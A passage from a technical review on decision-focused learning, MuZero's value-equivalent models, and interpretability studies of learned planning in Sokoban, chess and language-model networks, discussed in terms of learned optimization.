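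*Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) replaces the solver with a neural network that selects edges in a graph. Engineers could test a system like this by giving its forecasts to an exact solver. If the decisions got worse, that would show the forecasts had adapted to the neural network's mistakes. Comparing two exact solvers could not reveal this kind of distortion.

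### Changes in the data and the inputs

Decision-focused predictors can also fail without any change to the solver or the constraints. *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* (Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith, 2023) gives the example of a coffee stand whose owner decides each day whether to make ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate, depending on the temperature. Suppose hot chocolate earned the most on every cold day in the data and ice cream earned the most on every hot day. Training on regret then requires only that the forecast for cookies is never the highest on those days. That forecast can be far too low, so the owner may miss the mild days when cookies would earn the most.

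This is the same weakness as in the closed-route example, exposed by a new temperature instead of a new constraint. Schutte and colleagues point out a related bias that remains even with plenty of data. An option with highly variable returns is more often the best one in hindsight, so training adjusts its forecast more often than those for steadier options.

Their remedy is to compute regret from a less noisy estimate of the average costs, with a solver that allows for errors in that estimate, or both. Using these losses with two existing decision-focused methods generally improved decisions on test data in three problems. The constraints stayed the same, so the results show better generalization to new cases but not to new decisions. A less noisy estimate would not have corrected the errors in the one-block example, where regret on the original trip was already zero.

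*Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which the objective and the data change over time. Its algorithms update the predictor as new results arrive, and they outperform two standard benchmarks on a knapsack problem. Retraining is a sensible way to deal with change, but the external training process does the adapting, so the results don't show how a frozen predictor would have performed.

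Other tests alter the predictor's inputs on purpose. In *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, Farhat (2023) compares ten decision-focused methods with accuracy training on a shortest-path, a portfolio and a knapsack problem. The attacks move every feature by a small amount in whichever direction most increases either the prediction error or an approximation of regret. Farhat hypothesizes that the most robust predictors lead to optimal decisions while keeping their forecasts close to the true values. This agrees with the routing results, where the more accurate methods transferred better, but PEAR's performance on the knapsack shows that less accurate forecasts don't always transfer worse. The attacks also leave the set of allowed decisions unchanged, so a predictor can withstand small changes in the weather data and still have no usable forecast for a road that it never needed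 to compare.

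## Learned models inside planning agents

Most of the predictors described so far made one set of forecasts for one decision. An agent that faces a series of decisions can plan by using a learned model of its environment to predict where different actions would lead. Engineers can train the model to predict what the agent will observe, or only the quantities that matter for choosing actions. The second kind is the sequential counterpart of a decision-focused predictor. The search that uses the model is ordinary code, so researchers can remove it, replace it, or run it with the true environment instead of the learned model.

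### Value equivalence

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected total of future rewards from following it there, with rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. Planning programs often compute values by repeating one update. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the update is

$$\mathcal T_\pi v(s) = \mathbb E\bigl[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\bigr],$$

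where $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $S'$ is the next state. A learned model gives its own version of the update, $\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v$. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call the model value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal V$, if

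$$\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v = \mathcal T_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal V.$$

Suppose an action takes a van to junction J or junction K with equal probability, and $v$ is 4 at J and 8 at K. A model that always sends the van to a third junction L, where $v$ is 6, gives the same update if it also predicts the right reward, even though the real van never goes to L. Adding a second function to the set, with values of 1 at J, 1 at K and 5 at L, rules this model out, because the true average is 1 and the model's is 5. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include all of them, only a perfect model can remain.

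Planning doesn't require a perfect model. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give each policy in $\Pi$ its true value. Many models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every policy, because a model may be wrong about anything that has no effect on rewards, such as the background of an image. If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy, any plan that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The guarantee can fail if even one of those policies is missing, because it may be the only optimal one, and if the model undervalues it, the planner will choose a worse policy.

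Value equivalence is stricter than low regret. If routes A and B have true costs of 10 and 12, a forecast of 1 and 100 still leads to the right choice, but a model that is value-equivalent for a set of policies covering both routes has to predict 10 and 12. If the set includes only policies that take route A, the model can assign any cost to B. An agent that later needs to evaluate B may then have the wrong cost for it, as the delivery company did after A closed.

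### How MuZero plans

MuZero is a DeepMind program from 2020 that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched using the actual rules of the game, whereas MuZero learns a model to use in their place. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the two programs differ mainly in where the search gets its model.

MuZero's learned part consists of three functions:

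- The representation function turns the current observation into a latent state, a list of numbers with no prescribed meaning.
- The dynamics function takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function takes a latent state and outputs a value and a policy prior, which is a probability for each possible action.

Before each move, a program called Monte Carlo tree search uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures from the current latent state. In each simulation, it follows actions down the tree until it reaches one it hasn't tried. It then calls the dynamics function to get the next latent state, and uses the predicted reward and value to update its estimates for every action on the path. At each latent state $z$, it follows the action $a$ with the highest

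$$Q(z,a) + c\,P(a\mid z)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the estimated return, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried an action, $P$ is the policy prior, and $c$ is about 1.25. After the simulations, MuZero chooses its real move with probabilities based on how often the search tried each move.

The prior strongly influences which action the search tries next. Suppose the search has tried action 1 six times, with an estimated return of 0.5, and action 2 three times, with an estimated return of 0.6. If the prior gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their scores are 0.93 and 0.79, so the search tries action 1 again. With equal probabilities, the scores would be 0.77 and 1.07, and the search would try action 2.

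To train the three functions, MuZero replays part of a past game and feeds the actual moves into the dynamics function for several steps. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with later rewards plus an estimate from the search, and the policy prior with the share of visits the search gave each move. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the transitions themselves have no training target. A latent state can therefore misrepresent the board without increasing the loss, as long as the rewards, values and policies computed from it are right. According to Grimm and colleagues, under mild assumptions MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

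MuZero as a whole is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, as is a predictor combined with its solver. But programmers wrote MuZero's search, and the learned dynamics function only has to predict what follows from one action at a time.

### Testing the model without its usual guidance

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether MuZero's model is value equivalent. The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They first used the learned models to predict the total reward over the next few steps, and compared the predictions with the reward in the true environment.

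For an agent's own policy, the models' errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew as the horizon lengthened to the number of steps unrolled in training (10 in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, 5 in Breakout). So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had collected their training data.

Unfamiliar behaviour led to larger errors. He et al. ranked every sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and every sequence of four in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely the sequence, the larger the error, in all three environments.

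A sensible agent would never follow many of those sequences, so He and colleagues also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the better policies that came later. That limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model doesn't predict that it will do better. In Breakout, the pattern was weaker over 5 steps, but over 50 steps the errors were much larger and the pattern was clearer.

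The second experiment tested planning. Jinke He and colleagues ran the tree search with either the learned model or the true environment, and either the policy prior or equal probabilities for all actions. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the dynamics.

Without the policy prior, search with the learned model worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than search with the true environment. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior and enough simulations, search with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was far smaller than with the true environment. In Breakout, search with the learned model never beat the prior. Early in Cart Pole training, the prior kept the search near familiar actions, where the model's errors were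 smaller.

This is a harsh test, because random play produces the kinds of sequences the model predicts badly. Complete MuZero agents, which use the value function, did substantially better than their policy priors throughout training. But planning with the true environment worked well under the same conditions, so the search procedure alone can't explain the failures.

The experiments also don't show that training for value caused the errors. The agents' data came mostly from actions they already favoured, so a model trained to predict observations from the same data would have had equally few examples of other actions. He et al. leave the comparison between the two kinds of model to future work.

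### How much of the agent's skill depends on search

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off MuZero's search in different parts of training and use. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. The table gives median scores, scaled so that an untrained policy scores 0% and the complete agent scores 100%.

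| Where the agent uses tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these, but not at test time | 90.3% |
| Both of these and at test time | 100% |

An agent that trained with search but acted without it kept about nine tenths of its strength. Training makes the policy prior imitate the search's choices, so the network's weights contain much of what the search found. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake this agent for one that was still searching.

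In a separate test of fully trained agents, removing the search lowered performance by 7.4 percentage points. Search at test time helped a lot only in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum, and in Go. The advantage that He and colleagues measured in their three environments looks larger, so the effect probably depends on the task and on how closely the prior has come to match the search.

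Hamrick and colleagues also tried the same learned functions with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, and performance dropped catastrophically. It dropped even when the search used the true simulator, so errors in the learned dynamics can't fully explain the result. In that case, the only learned part still in use was the value function, which they suspect has larger errors for actions that the policy prior rates as unlikely. Breadth-first search tries all of those actions, while Monte Carlo tree search mostly avoids them. MuZero's value function works well only with the search it was trained with.

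Similar limits appeared in new environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of Pac-Man and tested them on others. Searching with the learned model raised scores slightly up to 125 simulations per move, but beyond that they fell sharply. Searching with the true simulator helped more, but scores still levelled off well below what training on the new mazes would have achieved. Even a perfect model of the environment doesn't make up for a value function and policy prior that don't generalize.

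### Training the model on more than value

If value-only training leaves out information that a new situation requires, training the model to predict more should help. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by also training MuZero to reconstruct its observations. The model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, found a clearer benefit on levels the agent had not seen in training. They used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games with automatically generated levels, and trained agents on 500 levels of each game. MuZero did better on new levels than a similar agent with no model or search. Adding a self-supervised loss, which trains the network to predict parts of its own data, improved the results further. The three losses they tested trained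 the network to reconstruct the image, to tell a real future frame from an unrelated one, or to predict its own later latent states.

These additions helped much less on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, when the agent trained on 45 tasks and then faced tasks with new reward functions. Unlike new levels, which change the layout but keep the objective, new tasks change the objective. The agent can predict the arm's movements better without knowing which movements the new task rewards, and its value function and policy prior still reflect the old tasks.

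Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, examined what MuZero's latent states contain. They trained MuZero with a decoder that turns these states back into images or board positions, using Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoded boards stayed fairly accurate for several prediction steps, then blurred. The Atari images deteriorated faster, especially beyond the five steps used in training, and small moving objects such as the ball often blurred or disappeared.

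In Gomoku, MuZero's model sometimes predicted the value correctly while getting the board wrong. Its search has no access to the rules, so some branches of the search tree placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after a player had won. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurred, but for up to about ten moves after the end of the game, the predicted values still correctly showed who had won.

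Guei and colleagues conclude that planning corrects the model's errors. In Go, single value estimates several steps ahead were often too high or too low, but averages over 15 or 30 steps had much smaller errors. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Averaging made no significant difference in Pong. Larger searches improved play in Go and Gomoku, but thousands of simulations per move made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman.

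This is compatible with the failures that He and colleagues found, because Guei and colleagues kept the policy prior and the value function. Their search therefore stayed mostly in states similar to those seen in training, where errors were small enough to average out. They also used a decoder, which trained the networks on observations as well as value. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength, but the latent states of an ordinary MuZero, which lacks one, may contain less information about the board.

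### Models trained to rank policies

More recent work applies the same idea to models that people use to choose between plans. A digital twin is a simulation of a real system, such as a patient or a factory, on which people can try out policies. In *DT²*, Amad and van der Schaar (2026) train digital twins to rank candidate policies correctly while still simulating the system reasonably well. The policies' true values are usually unknown, so a separate method estimates them from recorded data. The training loss combines simulation error with a penalty for ranking the policies wrongly.

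One of their examples is a sequential version of the earlier one in which two lines crossed in the wrong place. An action $a$ changes the state by $a - a^3$ plus noise, but the model can only fit a straight line, $\beta a$. The training actions are spread evenly between $-1.5$ and 1.5, and least squares with unlimited data gives $\beta = -0.35$ because the cubic term dominates for large actions. The candidate policies use actions of $-0.58$, 0 and 0.58, and the true effect increases across these three values, so the least-squares model ranks the policies in reverse order. Training on the ranking gives a positive slope, which fits the full range worse but orders the candidates correctly.

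Across six simulated control tasks and several types of neural network, the method cut average regret from 4.08 to 1.88 and raised squared error by 17%. In a cancer treatment simulation, Amad and van der Schaar tested 11 policies that the twin had not been trained on. Regret fell from 95.9 to 49.3, and the rank correlation with the policies' true order rose from 0.40 to 0.50.

This result contrasts with He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies badly. It isn't conclusive, since the standard error on each regret figure was about 18. The twins also had two advantages. In the main experiments, simulation error had nine tenths of the weight in the loss, and the data came from every candidate policy instead of mostly from the actions one agent favoured. Choosing among 11 fixed policies also requires less accuracy from a model than searching over long action sequences,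 because the search can select the sequences whose value the model overestimates most.

Focusing on value does not guarantee an improvement. Amad and van der Schaar adapted VaGraM, an earlier method that gives more weight to prediction errors that strongly affect value. Their version had higher regret than the best ordinary simulation model on all six control tasks. VaGraM was designed for agents that keep collecting data, so the comparison may be unfair.

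Other papers focus on how planners use their models. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) argues that research on decision-aware training has neglected where a model's errors fall and hasn't compared models with the same total error. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) notes that prediction accuracy and planning performance often diverge. Its method combines the costs that several saved versions of a model assign to each plan, without changing the models.

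*D-JEPA* (2026) moves part of the comparison into the learned system. It trains a network on sets of predicted futures that share a starting situation and goal, using the results of carrying them out. The network learns to rank the futures to select which should guide the agent's actions, whereas MuZero compares options with a fixed formula. The network is closer to a learned optimizer than MuZero's dynamics function is, although it only ranks futures that it receives.

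### How far this carries over to one-step predictors

Training corrects both MuZero's learned functions and one-step decision-focused predictors mainly where their own search or solver uses them, so both can be unreliable elsewhere. When MuZero searches without its policy prior, or uses breadth-first search, it relies on estimates that its usual search seldom used. Similarly, a new trip across the grid made the solver rely on comparisons that training never tested.

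The causes are only partly the same. The delivery company knows what every road cost on past trips, including the roads its vans didn't take, so its predictor's errors on unused roads come from the loss, not a lack of data. MuZero observes only the results of its own actions, so some of its errors would occur under any loss. Its results therefore can't show how much damage decision-focused training does by itself.

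MuZero's loss also differs from regret in that it compares predicted rewards and values with real outcomes. If the agent tries an action whose value the model exaggerates, training corrects the estimate. MuZero's errors should therefore come mostly from gaps in what it has learned, with less of the systematic exaggeration seen in the portfolio forecasts.

MuZero's dynamics function takes an action as an input, so it has to represent the consequences of individual actions in some form. A routing predictor outputs all its costs at once and doesn't have to represent consequences. Evidence that MuZero's model represents them is therefore not evidence that a decision-focused predictor does.

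The policy prior is the part of MuZero most like a predictor trained on decision quality. It is an implicit policy that turns an observation into a recommended action without calling the dynamics function or the tree search. Its strong play shows that a network can reproduce most of a search's results without running the search program, but it doesn't show whether the network does some searching within its layers.

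## What studies of network internals show about learned search

Several research groups have looked inside networks similar to MuZero's policy prior, mostly ones that solve puzzles or play chess, to see whether they contain plans and, if so, how those plans arise.

### Reading a plan and changing it

A running network computes long lists of numbers called activations. If it forms a plan before acting, the plan has to be somewhere in those numbers. To look for it, researchers record the activations, note what the agent did afterwards, and train a probe to predict the later behaviour from the earlier activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one. For each possible answer $k$, such as "the box on this square will move left", it computes a score

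$$\ell_k = w_k^\top g,$$

where $g$ is the list of activations and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

A probe may predict well because it has learned to solve part of the puzzle from the board position alone. Researchers therefore compare it with a probe that receives only the raw input, or with one trained on a network with random weights. Even if the probe outperforms these baselines, the network may contain the information without using it.

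To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour follows. The simplest edit adds $w_k$ to $g$. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, use the smallest change that raises the score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$g' = g + \frac{\max(0,\ \alpha - w_k^\top g)}{\lVert w_k\rVert^2}\,w_k.$$

If the score is 5 and $\alpha$ is 30, the edit raises it by 25. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes.

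These methods are better at finding plans than at finding searches. Taufeeque and colleagues define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. A network could retrieve a plan from memory without searching, much as a commuter knows the way to work without comparing routes.

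### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for this game without a model of the environment or a search program. Its network keeps a grid of activations that lines up with the board. Before each move, the network runs three layers three times, and it carries the activations forward to the next move.

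After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of the test levels. An ordinary convolutional network solved 92%, and a network designed around simulated future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behaviour, specifically whether it generalizes to new layouts, learns from little data and does better with extra time to compute. Their agent did all three, but a large collection of learned heuristics might do so too.

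In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to study the activations of an agent of this type. For each square, one set of probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe read only the 32 activations for its square in one layer, and both sets did far better than probes that read the raw board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the plans decoded by the probes became steadily better predictions of its later behaviour.

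Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built two sets of 200 levels, one to test the agent's own route and one to test a box's route. Each level had a short and a long solution, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of the first set and pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the second. Random vectors of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1%. The box edits worked less well in the first layer, succeeding in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random vectors.

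Those levels were handmade and easy. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the predicted box direction changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Editing the predicted direction of the agent itself worked in only 7.1% of cases, although the probe for that direction also predicted fairly well. A network can therefore contain a prediction that a probe can read but that has little effect on what the network does.

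The agent sometimes walked in a circle early in a level, despite a small penalty for every step. During these circles, the accuracy of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at similar times in other episodes. Making the agent stand still for six steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early circles. Training probably reinforced the circles because they delay irreversible pushes until the plan is better.

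### How the agent builds the plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis from activations to weights. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations the size of the board. Of these, 59 are path channels, whose activations describe future paths. For example, a high value on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

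The weights that connect the channels extend paths a little at a time:

- The network first marks short path segments next to the boxes and targets.
- Further weights extend the segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
- Obstacles produce negative activations, which the same weights carry back along a blocked path, erasing it and leaving room for another.
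- If two paths leave a square in different directions, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the activations before one took over. When the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

The 2025 paper concludes that the agent is a mesa-optimizer. The 2024 paper, by an overlapping team, had concluded with low confidence that this kind of network does not search. The team had found no representation of how good each plan was, and the agent's need for extra computing time did not track the number of positions a standard search program had to examine.

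The later work resolves part of this doubt, because it shows competing routes and a mechanism that selects one. It is less clear what the mechanism scores. The training reward penalizes every step, but the path activations don't encode a route's length. The agent tends to take the shorter route because that route's segments join first. If segments grew by one square per update from each end, a route of 6 squares would be complete after 3 updates and one of 10 squares after 5. By then, the shorter route could have suppressed the longer one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this timing effect to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

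Breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also finds the shortest path in a maze by spreading outwards until it reaches the goal, so the lack of a length score doesn't rule out search. But without such a score, it is harder to say that the network explicitly represents its objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, because the preference for short routes lies in the timing of the process. This is probably the best-documented case of learned search, but it isn't a clear case of a learned optimizer under the strictest reading of that definition.

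The agent is unlikely to be using stored solutions, because the weights that extend paths are the same at every square and so can't contain routes for particular levels. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, yet it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4. But in a different test of larger boards, with a simpler output module, the 2024 network solved only 64 of 484 levels that exceeded the training size in both dimensions. It also failed on zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, however long it had to compute.

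### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the network that recommends moves, without the search. This part turns a position into move probabilities in one pass through 15 layers, and has separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

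They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle has a single best line of at least three moves, counting both players', so the third is the player's move after the opponent's reply. If the network looks ahead, that third move should affect its choice of the first.

To test this, they used activation patching. They altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece, in a way that changed the strong network's answer but had little effect on the weaker network's. Then they ran the strong network on the original position while copying in the activations for one square from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this on the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the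 first move's destination and the altered square, averaged 0.55.

They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting a single number in it to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the component's other 4,095 numbers to zero together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

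Pattern matching is a more plausible explanation here than in Sokoban. Many chess puzzles follow familiar patterns, such as a sacrifice, a forced capture and checkmate. A network that recognizes the pattern could retrieve the third move along with the first. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% in the original collection. The results were weaker for the other selected puzzles.

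One experiment counts against simple retrieval. Some network components follow the moves of a particular type of piece. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the rook's destination square through the rook components. They did the same for knights and bishops. The log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute what the piece could do from its future square, although a sufficiently detailed stored pattern might also include that information.

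Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing different lines of play, and they did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives evidence that it represents several possible sequences. The behaviour varies greatly between positions. Representing several sequences is a step towards search, but search also requires evaluating them and using the result.

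### Correct answers that don't reach the output

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) shows that Leela's network can look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. The researchers applied the network's output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move it would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

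When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead appeared to work much as before. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. In 97% of cases, the network's separate win estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The correct moves were mostly checks, captures and sacrifices, which the last layers tended to replace with quieter moves. Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved. When the researchers ran the search program that supplies the network's training targets, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average,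 so the training objective would have favoured that move. A general tendency towards safe moves seems to have carried over to positions where such moves were wrong.

This complicates tests of decision-focused predictors. A predictor that fails after the constraints change might contain a working search that later layers override. Researchers who found a search inside a predictor would still have to show that the predictor's forecasts depend on the search's result.

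### Planned rhymes in a language model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The researchers gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit", either of which could end that line with a rhyme. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

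The intervention is evidence of a plan because it shows that the future word affects the words that lead up to it. The evidence for search is weaker, because two candidates could become active through learned associations between rhyming words, and the stronger one could win without any comparison of the lines they would produce. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) add that such explanations hold only for the prompts that the researchers examined, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

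Neural networks don't always learn an algorithm for tasks that seem to require one. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who found that neural networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general procedure.

### When training should favour search

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. The Sokoban network, whose design dates from the same year, has only 1.29 million parameters, so scale may matter less than they expected. The network fits the conditions they list for learned optimization fairly well.

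They expect a preference for simple models to favour search, as the variety of situations does in their toy model. Listing every turn through one long maze takes a lot of information, but a procedure for solving mazes can be short, so training that strongly favours short descriptions might find the procedure even if it uses only one maze. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, because it favours answers prepared in advance.

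The network also needs enough capacity to run a search, and memory helps because it lets the network build on intermediate results. Finally, gradient descent has to reach the search algorithm through small improvements, which may be difficult if a partial algorithm performs no better than none. The Sokoban agent's algorithm looks easier to reach than most, since extending a path by even a few squares could help the agent choose its next push.

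| Condition | Sokoban agent | Leela's policy network | Typical decision-focused predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of problems | 900,000 levels with different layouts | Chess positions from many games | New costs, usually with the same allowed decisions |
| Computation per decision | Three layers run three times, with memory | One pass through 15 layers | One pass, often through a single linear layer |
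| Search outside the network | None | Tree search, which also supplies the training targets | The solver, on every decision |
| What the output must contain | A good next move | The moves favoured by a search | Costs that lead the solver to a good decision |

Leela's network shows that a network that runs only once can still look ahead if it has enough layers. The differences in the last two rows matter more. The Sokoban agent has no other component to work out its moves, and Leela's network has to imitate the results of a search. A decision-focused predictor only has to supply costs, and when costs enter the decision linearly, an exact solver given accurate average costs already finds the best decision. A search inside the predictor could improve that decision only if something else went wrong, such as solver errors that the predictor could learn to anticipate.

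No published study appears to have tested this prediction about what training will produce by looking for search inside a decision-focused predictor. The Sokoban methods would need some adjustment. Suppose a deep network receives the list of open roads and predicts costs of (1, 100) for two routes whose true costs are 10 and 12. Finding the best route with a probe of the last layers would be little evidence of search, because the forecast itself encodes that route. Finding the true costs in the middle layers would be more informative.

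Researchers could then edit the represented cost of A from 10 to 15. If the network compares costs and encodes which route has the lower one, its output should switch to something like (100, 1). If it only estimates each cost separately, its forecast for A should rise while its forecast for B stays the same. With two routes, a single comparison would be enough to produce the switch, so a convincing test would need many routes, including combinations of costs and closures absent from the training data.

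### A neural network in place of the solver

The contrast with the Sokoban agent weakens if the solver is also a neural network. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* describes such a system for choosing roads in a network. In the first stage of training, a neural optimization layer receives true costs and learns to output a number between 0 and 1 for each road, indicating how strongly it selects that road. The loss combines the total cost of the selection with penalties for breaking the rules. Without the penalties, selecting no roads would give the lowest loss because its total cost is zero.

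In the second stage, the engineers freeze this layer and train the predictor through it. The predictor's forecasts produce a selection, and the true costs determine how good it is. In use, a simple decoding program turns the selection into a route without running a conventional solver.

It is unclear whether the layer searches. Over several rounds, it rescores each road based on the others currently selected and refines its selection, somewhat as the Sokoban agent extends and suppresses paths. The designers built in the repeated rounds, but the layer learned how to score roads during training. It might improve a candidate route step by step, or it might apply learned rules of thumb that usually produce a good one. Researchers could alter the selection between rounds and check whether later rounds repair it. This experiment would also be a version of Flint's test for an optimizing system.

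Even if the layer does search, the predictor that feeds it may not need to, just as with an ordinary solver. The predictor would gain more from compensating for a weak layer's mistakes, and it could probably do much of this by skewing its forecasts. If engineers trained the predictor and the layer together instead of freezing one of them, the boundary between the two would matter much less, and a search could develop across both.

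### Reasoning language models as predictors

A reasoning language model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, would also change the comparison. The delivery company could give such a model the weather, the traffic and the list of open roads, ask it to predict each road's cost, and train it on the regret of the resulting routes. This case is hypothetical, because the decision-focused predictors described so far were linear models or ordinary neural networks.

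The solver would still do the final comparison, so accurate costs would still be enough. But several other obstacles to search would be smaller. The written text serves as memory, and the model can write more of it for harder problems. The model may also have learned to compare options long before the company trained it on routes. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training needs $f(x)$ bits of selection to build a search of strength $x$. A model that already has this ability would need far fewer, perhaps only enough to start using it.

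Search could also occur over ways of reasoning. Sandmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model as a policy that guides a search over possible chains of thought. In their account, reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful chains. Within any one chain, the model may or may not compare several routes.

If the model listed three routes, added up their costs and chose the cheapest, its text would show the steps of a search. The company would still have to check that the forecasts depended on those steps. It could change the written cost of one route, let the model continue, and see whether the forecasts changed to match. If they didn't, the network might have produced the forecasts in some other way. The clearest evidence that a predictor searches and then encodes its decision would be text in which the model correctly estimated A at 10 and B at 12, chose A, and set B's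 forecast to 100 so that the solver would choose A too. Editing those estimates would also have to reverse the forecasts.

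## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness

Researchers need a predictor's weights and activations to find a search inside it, and outsiders often can't get these. Several measures of goal-directedness need only a system's behaviour. Researchers can change the effects of its actions and see whether its behaviour changes, compare its choices with those expected if it were pursuing a particular goal, or work out what it must know to succeed at many tasks.

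### Adapting when actions have different effects

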